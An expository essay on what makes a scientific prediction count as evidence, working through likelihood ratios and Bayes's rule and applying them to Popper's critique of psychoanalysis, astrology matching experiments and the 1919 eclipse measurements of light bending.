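# Comparing a theory's predictions with observations: what makes a prediction precise enough to count as evidence

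## Predictions, rivals and likelihoods

A widely shared view among philosophers of science and statisticians is that an observation supports a theory to the extent that the theory made it more probable than rival theories did. On this view, a theory gains a good deal of support if it predicted one narrow result and that result occurs. A vague theory gains little when events turn out as it allowed, because almost any events would have fit it. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether this account is complete, and in particular about whether a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory was not built to fit it.

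### Hypotheses and what follows from them

A hypothesis is a claim about the world that might be false, and a theory here means a hypothesis or a connected group of them. One hypothesis is that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it. We can't calculate how far a particular spring will stretch from this hypothesis alone, because it doesn't specify the amount of stretch per kilogram. A number that a theory leaves unspecified, and that we set by fitting data, is an *adjustable parameter*.

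Suppose an experimenter hangs one kilogram on the spring, sees it stretch three centimetres, and sets the parameter at three centimetres per kilogram. The theory now fits that measurement perfectly, but it would have fitted just as well if the spring had stretched five centimetres. Building or adjusting a theory to fit an observation already known is *accommodation*. With the parameter set, the theory implies that two kilograms will stretch the spring six centimetres. This is a *prediction*, a consequence of the theory that nobody used in building or adjusting it.

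A prediction in this sense need not concern the future. If a colleague measured the two-kilogram stretch last year and the experimenter made no use of the result, six centimetres is still a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains that older writers counted a consequence as a prediction only if no one had yet verified it when the theorist built the theory. Where the date matters, this report uses the term *advance prediction*.

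The prediction of six centimetres depends on the theory, but also on the ruler being accurate and on two kilograms being too light to deform the spring permanently. Claims like these, which a scientist must add to a theory to derive an observable prediction, are called *auxiliary assumptions*. If the spring stretches seven centimetres, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the measurement alone does not show which.

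### A fixed total of probability

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the actual observation if the hypothesis is true. In everyday English, the word suggests the probability of the hypothesis itself, which is a different quantity. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the difference in *The probabilistic turn*. If gremlins are bowling in the attic, noise from the attic is very probable. So when someone hears noise up there, the gremlin hypothesis has a high likelihood, even though it remains very improbable.

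The *likelihood ratio* is the likelihood under one hypothesis divided by the likelihood under a rival. It measures how strongly the observation favours the first over the second.

The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to all the possible outcomes must add up to one. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, compares probability to a lump of clay to be distributed over the outcomes. His example is a light that flashes red, green or blue each time someone presses a button. Putting more clay on red means taking some off green or blue.

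Consider two hypotheses about a light that can flash one of three colours. The sharp hypothesis gives red a probability of 90% and the other two colours 5% each, while the even hypothesis gives each colour a third. If the light flashes red, the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.333, a ratio of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the sharp hypothesis. If it flashes blue, they are 0.05 and 0.333, a ratio of about 6.7 to 1 against the sharp hypothesis. The even hypothesis spreads its probability equally, so it never gives more than a third to the colour that appears.

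On a single flash, then, the sharp hypothesis stands to lose more than it can gain. It comes out ahead over a series if red really does turn up often enough. Provided that each hypothesis treats the flashes as independent, the ratios multiply:

- Four reds and a blue give 2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7 × 0.15, or about 8 to 1 for the sharp hypothesis.
- Nine reds and a blue give about 1,140 to 1 for it.
- Six reds and four flashes of other colours give about 5 to 1 against it.

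The break-even point is a light that flashes red about 66% of the time. (Adding logarithms gives the same result as multiplying ratios, and one of the scoring rules for grading forecasters rests on this.)

The six-red series does not show that the even hypothesis is true. A third hypothesis, which gives red 60% and the other colours 20% each, makes the same ten flashes about 4.4 times as probable as the even hypothesis does. A likelihood ratio only ranks the hypotheses being compared, all of which may be false.

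A low likelihood does not by itself count against a hypothesis. If a coin is fair, any particular sequence of twenty tosses has a probability of about one in a million, but no one who sees such a sequence concludes from its improbability that the coin is bent. *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief* (Tokhadze, 2022) gives an example in which an improbable observation is strong evidence for the hypothesis that made it improbable. Two people both carry a gene variant that one person in 10,000 has. The probability that both carry it is about 0.00005 if they are siblings and 0.00000001 if they are unrelated, so the shared variant favours the sibling hypothesis by 5,000 to 1.

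### A measured quantity

The same reasoning applies to measurements, with a scale of values in place of three colours. Suppose one theory predicts that the temperature of a liquid lies between 20 and 21 degrees, with every value equally probable, and a rival theory spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 40. A thermometer marked in tenths of a degree shows 20.4. Under the narrow theory, that reading had a probability of one in ten, and under the wide theory, one in four hundred, so it favours the narrow theory by 40 to 1. Finer marks on the thermometer would reduce both probabilities in the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged.

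A reading of 23.0 had zero probability under the narrow theory, so it refutes that theory, assuming the thermometer works. The wide theory is consistent with the reading, as it would have been with almost any other.

Few real theories rule out a result so absolutely, and Yudkowsky gives an example closer to ordinary practice. A shopper notes the last two digits of the price of a bag of walnuts. A precise theory puts 90% on the digits being 51 and spreads the rest over the other 99 possibilities, about 0.1% each. A vague theory puts 90% on the fifties, or 9% on each number from 50 to 59. A price ending in 51 fits both "90%" predictions, but it favours the precise theory by 10 to 1. Precision helps a theory only when the predicted value is right. If three visits give 52, 51 and 58, the vague theory ends up ahead by roughly 800 to 1, because the precise theory gave each of its two misses only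 about one chance in a thousand.

Narrowing a prediction also helps only down to the error of the instrument. Suppose the thermometer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a degree, so that about a third of readings miss the true temperature by more than that. If it shows 20.5, the theory of "between 20 and 21" beats the theory of "between 0 and 40" by about 27 to 1. A perfect thermometer would give 40 to 1, but with this one the true temperature might lie outside the narrower range even though the reading falls in the middle of it. Narrowing the first theory to a range a tenth of a degree wide, centred on 20.5, raises the ratio to about 32 to 1. Narrowing it again to a hundredth of a degree leaves the ratio at about 32 to 1. With a perfect thermometer, those two steps would have raised the ratio to 400 to 1 and then 4,000 to 1.

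A more accurate thermometer can strengthen the evidence for or against a precise theory. With an error of a twentieth of a degree, a reading of 20.5 favors the theory that predicts exactly 20.5 over the wide theory by about 320 to 1. A reading of 20.3 favors the wide theory by about 9 to 1, although the old thermometer could hardly have distinguished 20.3 from 20.5.

All of these theories gave definite probabilities. But a theory with an adjustable parameter gives no single probability to a reading until someone fixes the parameter or averages over its possible values. Mercury's orbit is the case that requires such an averaged likelihood.

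### From the ratio to the odds

A likelihood ratio measures what an observation contributes. How probable a hypothesis is afterwards depends also on how probable it was before, and Bayes's rule connects the two. In its odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Here *E* is the observation, *H*₁ and *H*₂ are the rival hypotheses, and the vertical bar means "given". The last fraction is the *prior odds*, how probable one hypothesis is relative to the other before considering the observation. The fraction on the left is the *posterior odds*, the same comparison afterwards. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio. The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

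Sober gives the example of a population in which one person in a thousand has tuberculosis. A test comes out positive for 96% of those who have the disease and for 2% of those who do not. Susan tests positive. The likelihood ratio is 0.96 divided by 0.02, or 48 to 1 in favour of tuberculosis. But the prior odds were 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are 48 to 999 and the probability that Susan has the disease is under 5%. Most people in this population who test positive are healthy, because 2% of the healthy is a larger group than 96% of the sick.

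A second positive test multiplies the odds by 48 again. They become 2,304 to 999, a probability of about 70%. This assumes that the two tests err independently. If some harmless peculiarity of Susan's blood triggers the test every time, the second result adds almost no evidence.

Nobody disputes the rule itself, which is a mathematical theorem, but there is dispute about the prior odds. Susan's come from counting cases of a disease. Sober points out that no comparable count exists for a general theory such as Einstein's or Darwin's. Sober adds that if God had chosen which theories to make true by drawing balls from an urn, the urn's contents would supply the prior odds, but no one thinks theories become true that way.

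### Stopping at the ratio

In Bayes's rule, an observation can shift the odds only through the likelihood ratio. In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking turned this into a principle that doesn't depend on the rest of the rule. By the *law of likelihood*, an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Those who measure evidence this way generally add that the size of the ratio measures how strongly the observation favours the first hypothesis. Hacking's opening illustration, in the chapter *The law of likelihood*, is a scholar editing a thirteenth-century fragment of Cicero who does not know whether its source is reliable. The scholar finds a grammatical blunder that classical authors seldom made and medieval copyists often did, and guesses that the fragment is untrustworthy.

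The geneticist and statistician A. W. F. Edwards based an account of inference on likelihoods in 1972, and the statistician Richard Royall did the same in 1997. Royall separated three questions that people tend to confuse: how to interpret an observation as evidence, what to believe after seeing it, and what to do. The law of likelihood answers only the first. Royall saw no conflict in saying that Susan's positive test is strong evidence for tuberculosis over its absence and that she probably does not have tuberculosis.

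People who stop at the ratio are *likelihoodists*, while *Bayesians* multiply it by prior odds and report how probable the hypotheses now are. Likelihoodists stop there because two scientists with quite different opinions about a theory can often agree on what probability it gave to an observation. They can agree most easily when each hypothesis fixes a definite probability. In Royall's example, a new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients, where the old one succeeded about 20% of the time. The result favours a success rate of 80% over 20% by only 4 to 1, but 50% over 20% by nearly 90 to 1. The hypothesis "better than the old treatment" covers 50%, 80% and every other rate above 20%, so it has no likelihood until someone decides how much weight to give each rate. Likelihoodists regard such weights as too subjective and decline to supply them.

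Greg Gandenberger, in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, objects that this restraint makes the method useless for its purpose, because there is no good way to get from likelihood ratios to beliefs or actions without prior probabilities. Tokhadze replies that scientists with no basis for giving either of two theories a probability may still reasonably judge them about equally plausible, and can then use the ratio to decide which to favour. That seems right, though a judgement of equal plausibility is itself a modest sort of prior. Sober would use Bayes's rule when frequencies or other evidence can support the prior odds, as in diagnosing a disease, and otherwise report only the ratio.

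A given likelihood ratio also may not mean the same thing in every problem. Royall proposed 8 to 1 as a rough threshold for strong evidence, by analogy with drawing balls from an urn, where three white balls in a row favour an urn of only white balls over a half-white one by 8 to 1. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026) finds no reason to make the urn the standard for every other problem. Hacking had a similar worry by 1972. He imagined capturing an enemy tank with the serial number 2176, where the numbering starts at 1. The best-supported guess at the number of tanks is then 2,176, the smallest total possible. A measurement with ordinary bell-curve errors can give the same ratio as the comparison between 2,176 tanks and 3,000, but Hacking was not inclined to call the support in the two cases equal.

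A harder objection concerns rivals that someone thinks up after seeing the result. Suppose someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards and the top one is the ace of diamonds. This outcome had a probability of 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the pack is normal, so it favours the trick pack by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favoured a matching trick pack just as strongly. The statistician George Barnard noted that one rival is always available, the hypothesis that "things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

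Royall accepted the result. He held that the card is strong evidence for that trick pack over a normal one, and that anyone who remains unconvinced thought trick packs unlikely to begin with. In Bayesian terms, suppose there was a 1% chance that the pack was made up of 52 identical cards. That 1% is divided equally among 52 possible trick packs, so the all-aces-of-diamonds pack starts with 1/52 of it. Drawing the ace of diamonds multiplies that pack's probability by 52, to 1%. The draw rules out the other 51 trick packs but leaves the overall chance of a trick pack unchanged. If someone puts the card back, reshuffles and draws the ace of diamonds again, the odds on a trick pack rise by a factor of 52.

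The philosopher Deborah Mayo is not satisfied, and argues in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018) that the procedure is at fault. Someone who waits for the card and then names the matching trick pack is certain to report evidence of trickery, even when the pack is normal. In her view, a result does not support a claim if the procedure would have reported support whatever happened. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, trace this view to a tradition going back to the founders of significance testing, who considered evidence strong when the method would rarely yield such support for a false claim. On this view, what the investigator would have done with a different result is part of the evidence. A likelihoodist considers it irrelevant, because the likelihoods depend only on the hypothesis and the card that appeared.

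The same disagreement arises over scientific theories. The likelihood ratio does not include when a theory was devised or its author's motives. The economist John Maynard Keynes concluded in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary", and that a theory fits a fact equally well whichever came first. Predictivists hold that evidence supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when someone adjusted the theory to accommodate it. According to Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus in *State of the field*, most predictivists grant that accommodated evidence still gives some support. The cases that follow must settle whether anything beyond the likelihoods matters, such as when or how someone devised the theory, and if so, whether it matters in its own right or only as a clue to the theory's prior probability.

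## Psychoanalysis and horoscopes: statements that fit any outcome

The hypotheses about lights and thermometers gave every possible result a definite probability. Many theories of human character do not, yet their followers can point to many facts that fit. The philosopher Karl Popper met two such theories as a young man in Vienna just after the First World War. One was psychoanalysis, Sigmund Freud's theory that unconscious wishes and conflicts, many dating from childhood, shape what people do. The other was Alfred Adler's "individual psychology", which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority and the effort to overcome them.

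Popper worked for a time with Adler, who had set up guidance clinics for children in the city's working-class districts. Popper recalls in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) that he once described to Adler a child whose case did not seem particularly Adlerian. Adler had never seen the child, but he easily explained the case by inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his thousandfold experience. Popper replied that with this new case it had presumably become "thousand-and-one-fold".

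Popper suspected that Adler's first thousand cases were no better as evidence than the new one, because Adler had interpreted each in the light of those before it and then counted it as another confirmation. Popper thought the cases confirmed only that someone could use the theory to interpret a case.

### Two opposite acts

Popper gives the example of a man who pushes a child into the water intending to drown it, and another who sacrifices his life trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first man suffered from repression (he had shut a wish out of his conscious mind, but it still influenced him) and that the second had achieved sublimation, redirecting such a wish toward a socially valued end. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring to themselves, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting the rescue.

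Suppose a man is about to either drown someone or rescue them, and Freud's theory gives each act a probability of one half. A person with no theory might also say one half. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for either act, so neither can favour the theory. If the theory had put 90% on drowning, a drowning would have favoured it by 1.8 to 1, and a rescue would have counted 5 to 1 against it.

Popper wrote that the theories explain both acts "with equal ease", which is not quite the same as giving them equal probability. A Freudian knows that few adults drown children, and may think a rescue a hundred times more probable. But people who have never heard of Freud think so too, so the likelihood ratio is still 1. Popper's objection applies whenever a theory doesn't change the probabilities people would assign from common knowledge.

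Freud's explanation, unlike Adler's, assigns the two men different conditions. If an analyst could find out beforehand which man had repressed his wish and which had sublimated it, the theory would predict which of them was dangerous. In Popper's example, the analyst can only infer the repression from the drowning. Adler's explanation attributes the same feeling of inferiority to both men, so even a perfect measure of that feeling would not distinguish the murderer from the rescuer.

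### What Popper wanted to settle

A theory is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. Popper contrasted Freud's and Adler's theories with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars near the sun would appear out of place during an eclipse. Astronomers could have looked and found no such shift. Freud's and Adler's theories always fitted the observations, which their admirers regarded as a great strength but Popper came to see as their weakness. He concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a *risky prediction*, one that would probably fail if the theory were false.

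Popper meant falsifiability to settle which theories are scientific (the problem of demarcation), not which are true. He recalls that few in his circle would have said in 1919 that they believed Einstein's theory, and a theory that astronomers had refuted would still have been scientific. According to Barbara Von Eckardt's essay *Adolf Grünbaum* (1983), the accepted standard at the time was that a theory is scientific if observations have confirmed it well. Psychoanalysis seemed to pass that test easily, which is a large part of why Popper decided the test was wrong.

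Likelihood makes finer distinctions than falsifiability does. The precise theory about the price of walnuts did not strictly rule out any price, but a price far from its prediction still counted heavily against it. Popper allowed for something like this by saying that theories are testable to different degrees.

### Grünbaum's reply

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum agreed that the case for psychoanalysis was weak but thought Popper had found the wrong fault in it. Freud did make claims that could fail, such as that nobody develops paranoid delusions without repressed homosexuality. In a 1994 letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum pointed to two groups of people who should not exist if Freud was right: openly gay people with paranoia, whose homosexuality is not repressed, and paranoid people who feel persecuted by someone of the opposite sex, when Freud's account requires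 an original persecutor of the same sex. If Grünbaum has the facts right, Freud's claim is false and therefore falsifiable.

Popper had denied this. *The Degeneration of Popper's Theory of Demarcation* quotes him in 1974 as holding that Freud's theory "simply does not have potential falsifiers", because he could not think of any human behaviour that the theory could not interpret. In a talk described on a University of Pittsburgh page from 2006, Grünbaum protested that Popper's failure to imagine a test did not show that there was none. Popper had also complained that analysts dodged refutation with ad hoc hypotheses, which are added to rescue a theory from one failed prediction and have no independent test. Grünbaum found this complaint inconsistent with Popper's main claim, because a theory that nothing could refute would not need rescuing.

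In replying to Grünbaum's letter, the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave up the claim about paranoia but kept the rest of Freud. He called the claim implausible on its face and thought Freud's real contribution was a way of understanding people, seen in countless explanations of individual cases. One of his examples was an elderly man who fell asleep whenever stock market reports came on the radio. More than fifty years earlier, the man's father had told him to listen to such reports, and Nagel saw no credible explanation except that this order still troubled him unconsciously.

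Grünbaum suggested that the man fell asleep out of boredom. He added that Freud's own theory of therapy predicts the man would stop falling asleep once he had recovered the memory, but that Nagel did not say whether he had stopped. Without that information, the choice between the father and boredom as the explanation rests on what seems plausible. Grünbaum doubted that plausibility could decide even between Freud and later psychoanalysts. Some of them traced neuroses to the quality of a mother's care, while Freud had traced them to repressed sexual conflict, and each school found its own account convincing.

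Grünbaum's main complaint, though, was about how analysts collected their evidence. In *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1986), he argues that what patients say on the couch tends to reflect what the analyst expects to hear. Imagine that an analyst attributes a patient's headaches to buried anger at a brother, and the patient comes to agree and produces memories to match. If the interpretation is right, that might happen 90% of the time. If it is wrong, but patients pick up what their analysts believe, it might happen 80% of the time. The patient's agreement then favours the interpretation by only 9 to 8. A more precise hypothesis would not help, because the ratio is close to 1 only because the analyst's method tends to produce agreement either way. Grünbaum concluded that any good evidence for Freud's main doctrines would have to come from well-designed studies outside the consulting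 room. In an interview with Simply Charly, *Testing Freud* (2010), he described the findings from such studies as "rather sparse".

### Vague theories and stubborn followers

Von Eckardt explains that people who call psychoanalysis unfalsifiable may mean either that the theory is too loosely worded to contradict anything or that its supporters refuse to accept any contradiction. The philosopher Ernest Nagel made the complaint about wording in 1959. He argued that we must be able to work out what a theory implies before we look at the data, and that Freud's language was so metaphorical that nobody could say whether a given result followed from the theory or was merely suggested by it. The philosopher Frank Cioffi criticized Freud's conduct instead. He wrote in 1970 that Freud typically stated a hypothesis in a narrow sense until contrary evidence turned up, then interpreted it in a "broader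 and hazier" one.

A vague theory needs definitions, while stubborn followers need someone to write the prediction down beforehand and hold them to it. Until that happens, both faults affect the evidence in much the same way. Someone who predicts that the walnuts will cost 51, but would have claimed success at 58, is defending the vague theory that the price will be in the fifties. If the price is 51, that person deserves only the smaller credit due to the vague theory.

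Popper was wrong to say that nothing could refute Freud's theory, but he was right that Adler's thousand cases did not support Adler's. Interpreting a case successfully supports a theory only if such interpretations would fail more often if the theory were false. Neither Adler nor the Freudians Popper knew had shown that they would.

Falsifiability alone is also a weak recommendation for a theory. Grünbaum remarked in the *Simply Charly* interview that "the moon is made of green cheese" is falsifiable. Cioffi made a similar point about astrology, which Popper had used as a standard example of pseudoscience. Researchers can test astrology, and some have declared it false. A better test of psychoanalysis or astrology is whether anyone has obtained evidence that would have come out differently if the theory were wrong.

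### Thirty-nine identical sketches

Astrologers, like analysts, often cite their clients' agreement as evidence. Bertram Forer, a psychologist at a Veterans Administration clinic in Los Angeles, met a night-club graphologist who offered to read his character from his handwriting. The graphologist also claimed that the method was scientific because clients confirmed the readings. Forer suggested that a psychologist could give a reading blindfolded and get just as much confirmation.

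Forer then tried something similar on his introductory psychology class, as he reports in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). Thirty-nine students filled in a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading, hopes and ambitions. A week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", and Forer had taken most of them from a news-stand astrology book. He seated the students two places apart, on the pretext of a quiz, so that nobody could see a neighbour's copy.

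The students rated how well the sketch described them on a scale from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave it a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, an average of about 4.3. They accepted about ten of the 13 statements each. All but one agreed that they tended to be self-critical, and all but one agreed that they sometimes had serious doubts about their decisions. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had a similar one in their sketch, every student raised a hand.

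Forer compares such statements to saying that a person has two eyes, which is correct but does not distinguish one person from another. Most people worry, doubt and hold something back. They differ in how much they do so, but the sketch did not specify this.

The marks also show how little a feeling of good fit is worth as evidence. In this class, 34 students out of 39 gave a 4 or a 5 to a sketch that contained no information about them. Even if a perfectly accurate questionnaire earned a 4 or a 5 from everybody, a mark that high would favour "accurate" over "worthless" by only 39 to 34, about 1.15 to 1. (Forer did not give any students a real sketch of themselves, so the experiment leaves open whether that would have scored higher.)

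Thirty-eight students also gave the questionnaire itself a 4 or a 5, and the questionnaire ratings had no significant relation to how many of the sketch's statements a student had accepted. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4.

### Making astrologers choose

A matching task removes the advantage of vague descriptions. The experimenter gives someone a description and asks them to pick the person it describes out of a group, rather than asking that person whether it fits. A statement that fits everybody doesn't help with this choice. If each group has three people and the descriptions carry no information, the chooser will be right a third of the time. An astrologer who says that charts reveal character has to expect a higher rate, and the experimenter can ask how much higher before anyone makes a choice.

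The physicist Shawn Carlson (1983), in *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, describes an experiment in which astrologers tried to match natal charts to personality profiles. *Nature* published it in 1985. The astrologers had a background in psychology and the respect of their peers. In each trial they received a natal chart, which records the positions of the sun, moon and planets at a person's birth, and three profiles, one belonging to the chart's owner and two to people picked at random. The profiles came from the California Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of 480 true-or-false items. Carlson's astrological advisers had chosen it, judging it the closest to what a chart reveals. Code numbers kept the answers from both Carlson and the astrologers until all the choices were in. The advisers predicted that the astrologers would be right at least half the time.

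The astrologers were right 40 times out of 116, or 34%. If we treat the choices as independent, that result favours a success rate of one third over a rate of one half by about 280 to 1. The prediction of "at least half" also covers higher rates, such as 60% or 70%, but those fit the result even worse. The prediction was risky, but it could also have gained strong support, since 58 correct matches would have favoured one half over one third by more than 900 to 1.

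Carlson also asked 83 volunteers to pick the astrologer's account of their own chart out of three, and 28 of them, about a third, chose correctly. He drew no conclusion from this because the volunteers had done little better with the personality inventory. Of 56 who tried to pick their own profile out of three, 25 (45%) chose correctly. In a control group that saw only other people's profiles, 42% chose the same ones. If people cannot recognise a description of themselves from an established test, their failure to recognise an astrologer's is weak evidence against astrology. That inability is also another reason to distrust the high marks in Forer's class.

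Suitbert Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests*, rejects Carlson's verdict. The astrologers had named a first and second choice of profile, and Carlson had planned to count the two together but analysed them separately. Together, the two choices included the correct profile 86 times, compared with about 77 expected from guessing. Guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Ertel also found that the astrologers rated the correct profiles as fitting their charts slightly better than the others, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. He thought these results made Carlson's dismissal untenable but were not enough to establish astrology.

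The 86 correct first or second choices are weak evidence of skill. The advisers had made no prediction about second choices, so there is no predicted rate to compare with chance. Even the rate that fits the result best, 74%, is favoured over the guessing rate of two thirds by less than 5 to 1, and nobody proposed it until the data were in. Ertel's point about the size of the experiment is stronger. An astrologer who could pick the right profile 40% of the time would have a slight but real skill, and Carlson's 40 correct first choices favour pure guessing over that rate by only about 2 to 1. The test is therefore hardly evidence against a skill that slight, which the astrologers had not claimed, although it counts heavily against the prediction they did make.

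Ertel also attacks the auxiliary assumptions behind the astrologers' prediction. Teresa Hamilton, an astrologer Carlson had consulted, complained that the three profiles were often quite similar. If so, the astrologers might have chosen correctly less than half the time even if astrology were sound. Carlson could answer that his advisers had reviewed the design and called 50% the minimum they would expect.

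In 2024, the organisation Clearer Thinking ran a larger test, designed with the help of six astrologers and reported in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* (Greenberg and Ferretti, 2024). This test reversed the task. For each of 12 real people, astrologers read about 50 pieces of information, including a brief life story, and then chose that person's chart from five. The four false charts had the same birth year as the real one, so that astrologers could not pick it out by age, but different sun and moon signs, so that the charts would not be too alike. The main analysis covered 152 participants who had some experience of astrology and expected to do better than chance.

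The astrologers averaged 2.49 correct matches out of 12, where guessing would average 2.4, and none got more than 5. The five who described themselves as world-class experts averaged 2.2, though they thought afterwards that they had got about 10 right. If an astrologer claims to match ten people in twelve, a score of two is about 370,000 times more likely under guessing than under the claim. The feeling of a good fit misled the astrologers much as it had misled Forer's students.

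Greenberg and Ferretti also measured how often two astrologers picked the same chart. Guessers would agree 20% of the time. Across experience levels, the astrologers agreed between 21% and 28% of the time, and the five world-class experts agreed most often. This is relevant to Ernest Nagel's requirement that a theory should have definite consequences. If there were settled rules for reading a chart, trained readers would often agree even if astrology were false. With agreement this low, most of a reading seems to come from the individual astrologer.

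The best result for astrology came from an analysis that someone requested after the test. The researchers could confirm that 17 of the 152 were professionals, and those 17 averaged 3.29 right out of 12, or 27%. Guessing would produce an average that high about three times in a thousand. But the six with the strongest credentials, such as having written a book on astrology, averaged only 2.83. The professionals also did much better on three of the 12 people, whom they matched correctly 47% of the time, than on the other nine, whom they matched correctly about 21% of the time. If those three resembled the usual reading of their charts by luck, all 17 astrologers would have benefited from the same coincidence, and their scores would not be 17 independent pieces of evidence. Greenberg and Ferretti recommend a new test that admits only confirmed professionals, has enough of them to tell 27% from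 20%, and gives them many more than 12 people to match.

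## The eclipse of 1919: a prediction that could have failed

Popper contrasted the theories of Freud and Adler with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915. He admired the test of it that used photographs of the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that pulls masses together. General relativity instead holds that a mass such as the sun curves the space and time around it, and that planets and light follow the straightest paths they can through the curved region.

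Astronomers could test this with starlight that passes close to the sun on its way to the earth. If the sun bends the light, the star appears slightly out of place. The angles are tiny, so astronomers give them in arcseconds, of which there are 3,600 in a degree. For a ray that just grazes the sun's edge, they considered three values:

- no bending, if gravity does not affect light
- 0.87 arcseconds, if light falls towards the sun as Newton's law says a material body at that speed would
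- 1.75 arcseconds, if general relativity is right, because the curvature of space adds as much bending again

The largest of these is about the width of a two-centimetre coin seen from 2.4 kilometres away. Einstein had calculated the middle value in 1911, before he worked out the effect of curved space. It became known as the Newtonian value. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* defends that label because the astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar figure in 1804 using only Newton's physics.

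General relativity has no adjustable parameter that could change its predicted deflection of 1.75 arcseconds. The Cambridge astronomer Arthur Eddington, who believed the theory, wrote before the eclipse that a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds "would overthrow" it.

### Two expeditions and three telescopes

Stars that appear close to the sun are visible only during a total eclipse, and in 1919 the eclipsed sun stood in front of an unusually bright group of stars. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised two expeditions. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in northern Brazil. Eddington and a clockmaker, Edwin Cottingham, took one telescope to Principe, an island off West Africa.

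The astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun on glass plates and compared these with plates of the same stars taken at night, when the sun was elsewhere. Bending should shift the stars outwards from the sun, with the largest shifts for those closest to it. No usable star was right at the sun's edge, so even for the closest ones Einstein's theory predicted a shift of only about one arcsecond, or 0.015 millimetres on the plate. The astronomers had to calculate the bending at the edge from the measured shifts.

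A slight change in a telescope's focus can also shift the stars outwards by enlarging the whole picture. Enlargement moves the stars farthest from the centre most, whereas the bending of light moves those nearest it most. Astronomers can therefore separate the two effects if they have sharp images of enough stars at different distances from the centre.

*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) reported three sets of results. The smaller telescope at Sobral, with a four-inch lens, produced seven good plates with seven stars on each, and these gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds. At Principe, cloud left only two of 16 plates usable, with five stars on each, and these gave 1.61 arcseconds. The larger telescope at Sobral, an astrographic (a type built for mapping wide areas of sky), recorded up to 12 stars on each of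 16 plates, but the images were blurred. They gave 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian value, and Dyson and his colleagues gave this result almost no weight.

### What each set of plates favoured

The report gives errors of 0.12 for the four-inch telescope and 0.30 for Principe. These are *probable errors*, which astronomers of the time preferred to standard deviations. Half of measurements should fall within one probable error of the true value, and about two thirds within one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, multiplying the probable error by 1.48 gives the standard deviation. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, obtain standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.45.

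If the errors do follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio of Einstein's value to Newton's is

$$\exp\left(\frac{(x-0.87)^2-(x-1.75)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where *x* is the measured deflection, *s* is the standard deviation, and "exp" means the number 2.718 raised to the power in the brackets. The astrographic plates have no published error in the 1920 report. Crommelin, writing in *Nature*, estimated a probable error of about 0.3 from the disagreements between them, but suspected that a fault in the instrument had affected them all. With that estimate, the three sets compare as follows.

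| Plates | Deflection | Standard deviation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, four-inch | 1.98 | 0.18 | 80 million to 1 for Einstein |
| Principe | 1.61 | 0.45 | 3.7 to 1 for Einstein |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 | about 0.45 | 5 to 1 for Newton |

Although Principe is the more famous expedition, its plates favoured Einstein's value over Newton's by only 3.7 to 1. Anyone who forgot to convert the probable errors would get 19 to 1 instead. The plates gave stronger evidence against no bending at all, favouring Einstein's value over it by about 570 to 1.

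The ratio of 80 million to 1 is much less reliable than it looks, because it depends on how rarely a telescope with a standard deviation of 0.18 arcseconds would be wrong by 1.11 arcseconds, more than six standard deviations. Seven plates cannot establish that. If the true standard deviation was twice as large, the ratio falls to about 95 to 1. If there was instead a 1% chance of a hidden fault that made any result between 0 and 3 arcseconds equally probable, whichever theory was true, the ratio falls to about 290 to 1. This is because, if Newton's value were correct, a fault would be by far the most probable explanation for a reading of 1.98. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody make the same point when they call their own significance levels "indicative only".

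Either of those ratios would still be strong evidence, but the size of the original figure depends mostly on an assumption about the instrument.

### The plates that pointed to Newton

The astrographic plates show how misleading such an assumption can be. In October 1919 Eddington wrote to Dyson that he thought the probable errors of both Sobral telescopes were below 0.1. With a probable error of 0.1, the astrographic result would have favoured Newton by about four million to one. Yet the two telescopes had photographed the same stars from the same place during the same five minutes, and one gave twice the deflection of the other. At least one must have had an error much larger than the scatter of its plates suggested.

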